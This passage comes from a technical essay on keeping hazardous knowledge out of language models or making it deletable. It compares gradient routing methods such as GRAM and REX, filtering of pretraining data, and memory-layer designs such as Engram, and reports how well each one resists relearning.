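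A simpler experiment would take the existing SGTM model, delete only the removable heads or only the removable neurons, and measure how quickly biology knowledge returned with further training. The two sets have the same number of weights, so the comparison would avoid the usual problem that MLPs are larger. Shilov and colleagues always delete both sets together.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) provides better evidence about MLPs. Its method, GRAM, gives every block a small removable MLP for each sensitive subject, and all subjects share attention. The added MLPs for one subject form a module. In a test on real data, a model with 800 million weights learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, each with its own module. Text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module, and updated attention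 and the main MLPs half the time.

Attention thus had many chances to learn the sensitive subjects. Yet deleting a module left the model performing about as poorly on that module's subject as a filtered model, trained without that subject. When both were fine-tuned on about half a million tokens of the subject, the model with the deleted module didn't relearn it much more easily than the filtered model learned it. If attention had stored much of the subject and only lacked the right input, the knowledge should have come back faster. The result held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

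This shows that training can put nearly all of a model's knowledge of a subject into MLP weights that a developer can delete, at least as measured by this fairly mild test. It doesn't show that the knowledge would have gone there without the modules. Roland and colleagues report that other architectural choices can work equally well with the same number of weights, so the MLP may not be essential to the method. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses removable neurons for a related purpose, isolating passages that a model memorises word for word. It requires the same neurons to be active each time a passage recurs, and works less well when the labels identifying repeated passages are often wrong.

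These methods have to be in place when the model first learns the material, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. These models have many MLPs, called experts. The paper's method, REX, copies the experts that hazardous text uses unusually often and weakens the originals. It then continues training with attention frozen. In this stage, hazardous text updates the copies but not the original experts, and general text does the reverse. Both also update the router, which chooses between experts. The developer then deletes the copies.

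Deleting them from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its score on the WMDP biology questions by 48.4 percentage points, while general knowledge changed by less than 3. Jin and colleagues report that some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and some in weights that REX never updates, including attention. They suppress what remains with a light application of RMU. The results therefore fit the moderate claim better than the strict one, though the frozen weights also include embeddings and some MLPs that every token uses.

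After another 250 million tokens of training, the REX model's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the best unlearning method's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The original model had scored 83.2%. But with REX, the developer puts the removable experts back for this training, and they can absorb hazardous material that would otherwise enter the rest of the model. The developer then deletes them again before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the comparison is better evidence of safe updates by the developer than of resistance to attack.

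This line of work now includes much larger models than those in Cloud and colleagues' first experiments. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses models with up to 32 billion weights. To remove unwanted behaviour, it applies routing to small added modules and keeps the original model frozen.

### Filtering the training text

A developer who leaves hazardous text out of training doesn't need to know whether attention or MLPs would have stored it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

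The filter first searches each document for terms associated with hazardous biology. The strong version excludes any document with two or more such terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the weak version, a small language model checks the flagged documents in the final phase of training and puts the harmless ones back in the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

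The filtered models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. They scored at chance when they had to judge each answer to a WMDP biology question separately. On multiple-choice questions, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues note that choosing the longest option scores 46% on the original biology questions, so they removed questions that models could guess from the options alone. The REX model's 42.8% is below that 46% and may reflect very little knowledge of biology, while the best unlearning method's 78.3% clearly reflects more.

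Filtering was also much more durable than training a model to suppress the knowledge afterwards. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods in the comparison withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression from those methods but had no such effect on the filtered models.

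Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that a user or a search tool puts in the prompt. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, helped, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with hazardous documents in the prompt. Filtering also seems less useful against general tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on a small set of precise facts. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, so a developer loses a good deal of harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model was itself fairly weak, scoring about 50% on WMDP biology.

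Better filters may reduce the loss of harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same reduction in medical ability, this harmed other abilities less than removing documents did. It also worked better in larger models, and the largest would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level of medical ability as it would without filtering. They found that filtering can tolerate labelling errors given enough training, which weakens one of the main arguments for gradient routing.

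Filtering alone can't show where an ordinary model stores what it learns, but it does provide models trained without the material, which the proposed swap of value-output matrices would require. O'Brien and colleagues have released filtered and unfiltered models with the same design. However, models trained separately may represent the same information in different directions, so a swapped matrix could fail even if it held no hazardous facts.

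### Models with a separate store for facts

Another option is to give the model a component meant for facts and hope that training uses it. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three MLPs in a transformer with a large table of learned keys and values. Each position computes a query q, finds the k best-matching keys and returns a weighted average of their values:

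output = Σ_i s_i v_i, where s = softmax(q · k_i) over the selected keys

This closely resembles the key-value form of an ordinary MLP, except that only a few entries out of a million or more are active at once. The model splits each key in half so that searching the table takes less computation. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys can be paired in about a million ways, so the model compares its query with 2,048 half-keys instead of a million full keys.

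The gains were largest on factual questions. In a base model with 373 million weights, the improved memory design raised the score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, from 17.7 to 28.1. A mixture-of-experts model with more weights scored 19.9. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, rose only from 67.5% to 71.2%. Replacing more than about three MLPs made the model worse, even though the memory table stayed the same size, so the remaining MLPs must do work that a lookup table can't. The higher scores on factual questions suggest that the table holds facts, but the rest of the model may hold them too.

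Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, tested that more directly with Engram, a memory developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. Engram looks up the last two or three tokens in a table. When the model reaches "Needle", the pair "Space Needle" selects its own entries, so the name has something like an embedding of its own. The model then decides how much of the retrieved vector e to use, and adds roughly

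α · W_V e

to the residual stream. The gate α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on e and on the current residual stream, which already contains information from earlier words.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each. For the Engram model, they cut the number of specialised experts per layer from 72 to 55 and used the saved weights for a table of 5.7 billion weights. Scores on factual questions rose less than one might expect, from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA and from 19.2% to 19.4% on PopQA. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, rose by 5 points.

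One likely reason is that the table took over the early work of recognising names. Layer 5 of the Engram model most closely resembled layer 12 of the ordinary model, and the gate opened at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great". The model also became better at finding information in long prompts, which suggests that attention was needed less for joining neighbouring words.

Cheng and colleagues then switched the table off in the trained model. Scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. They conclude that Engram is the model's main store of factual knowledge. But the rest of the model had learned to rely on the table to recognise names, so later layers may still hold facts that they can't look up without it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the results are noisier because the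 model never trained without the table. A better test would be to switch the table off, train the model briefly on unrelated text, and measure how many facts returned.

Deleting a dangerous subject from the table would also be difficult. The table's entries correspond to short phrases, many of which have harmless uses, and different phrases can share an entry. Nothing in Engram's training stops the experts and attention heads from learning the same facts, so gradient routing would have to mask their updates as well.
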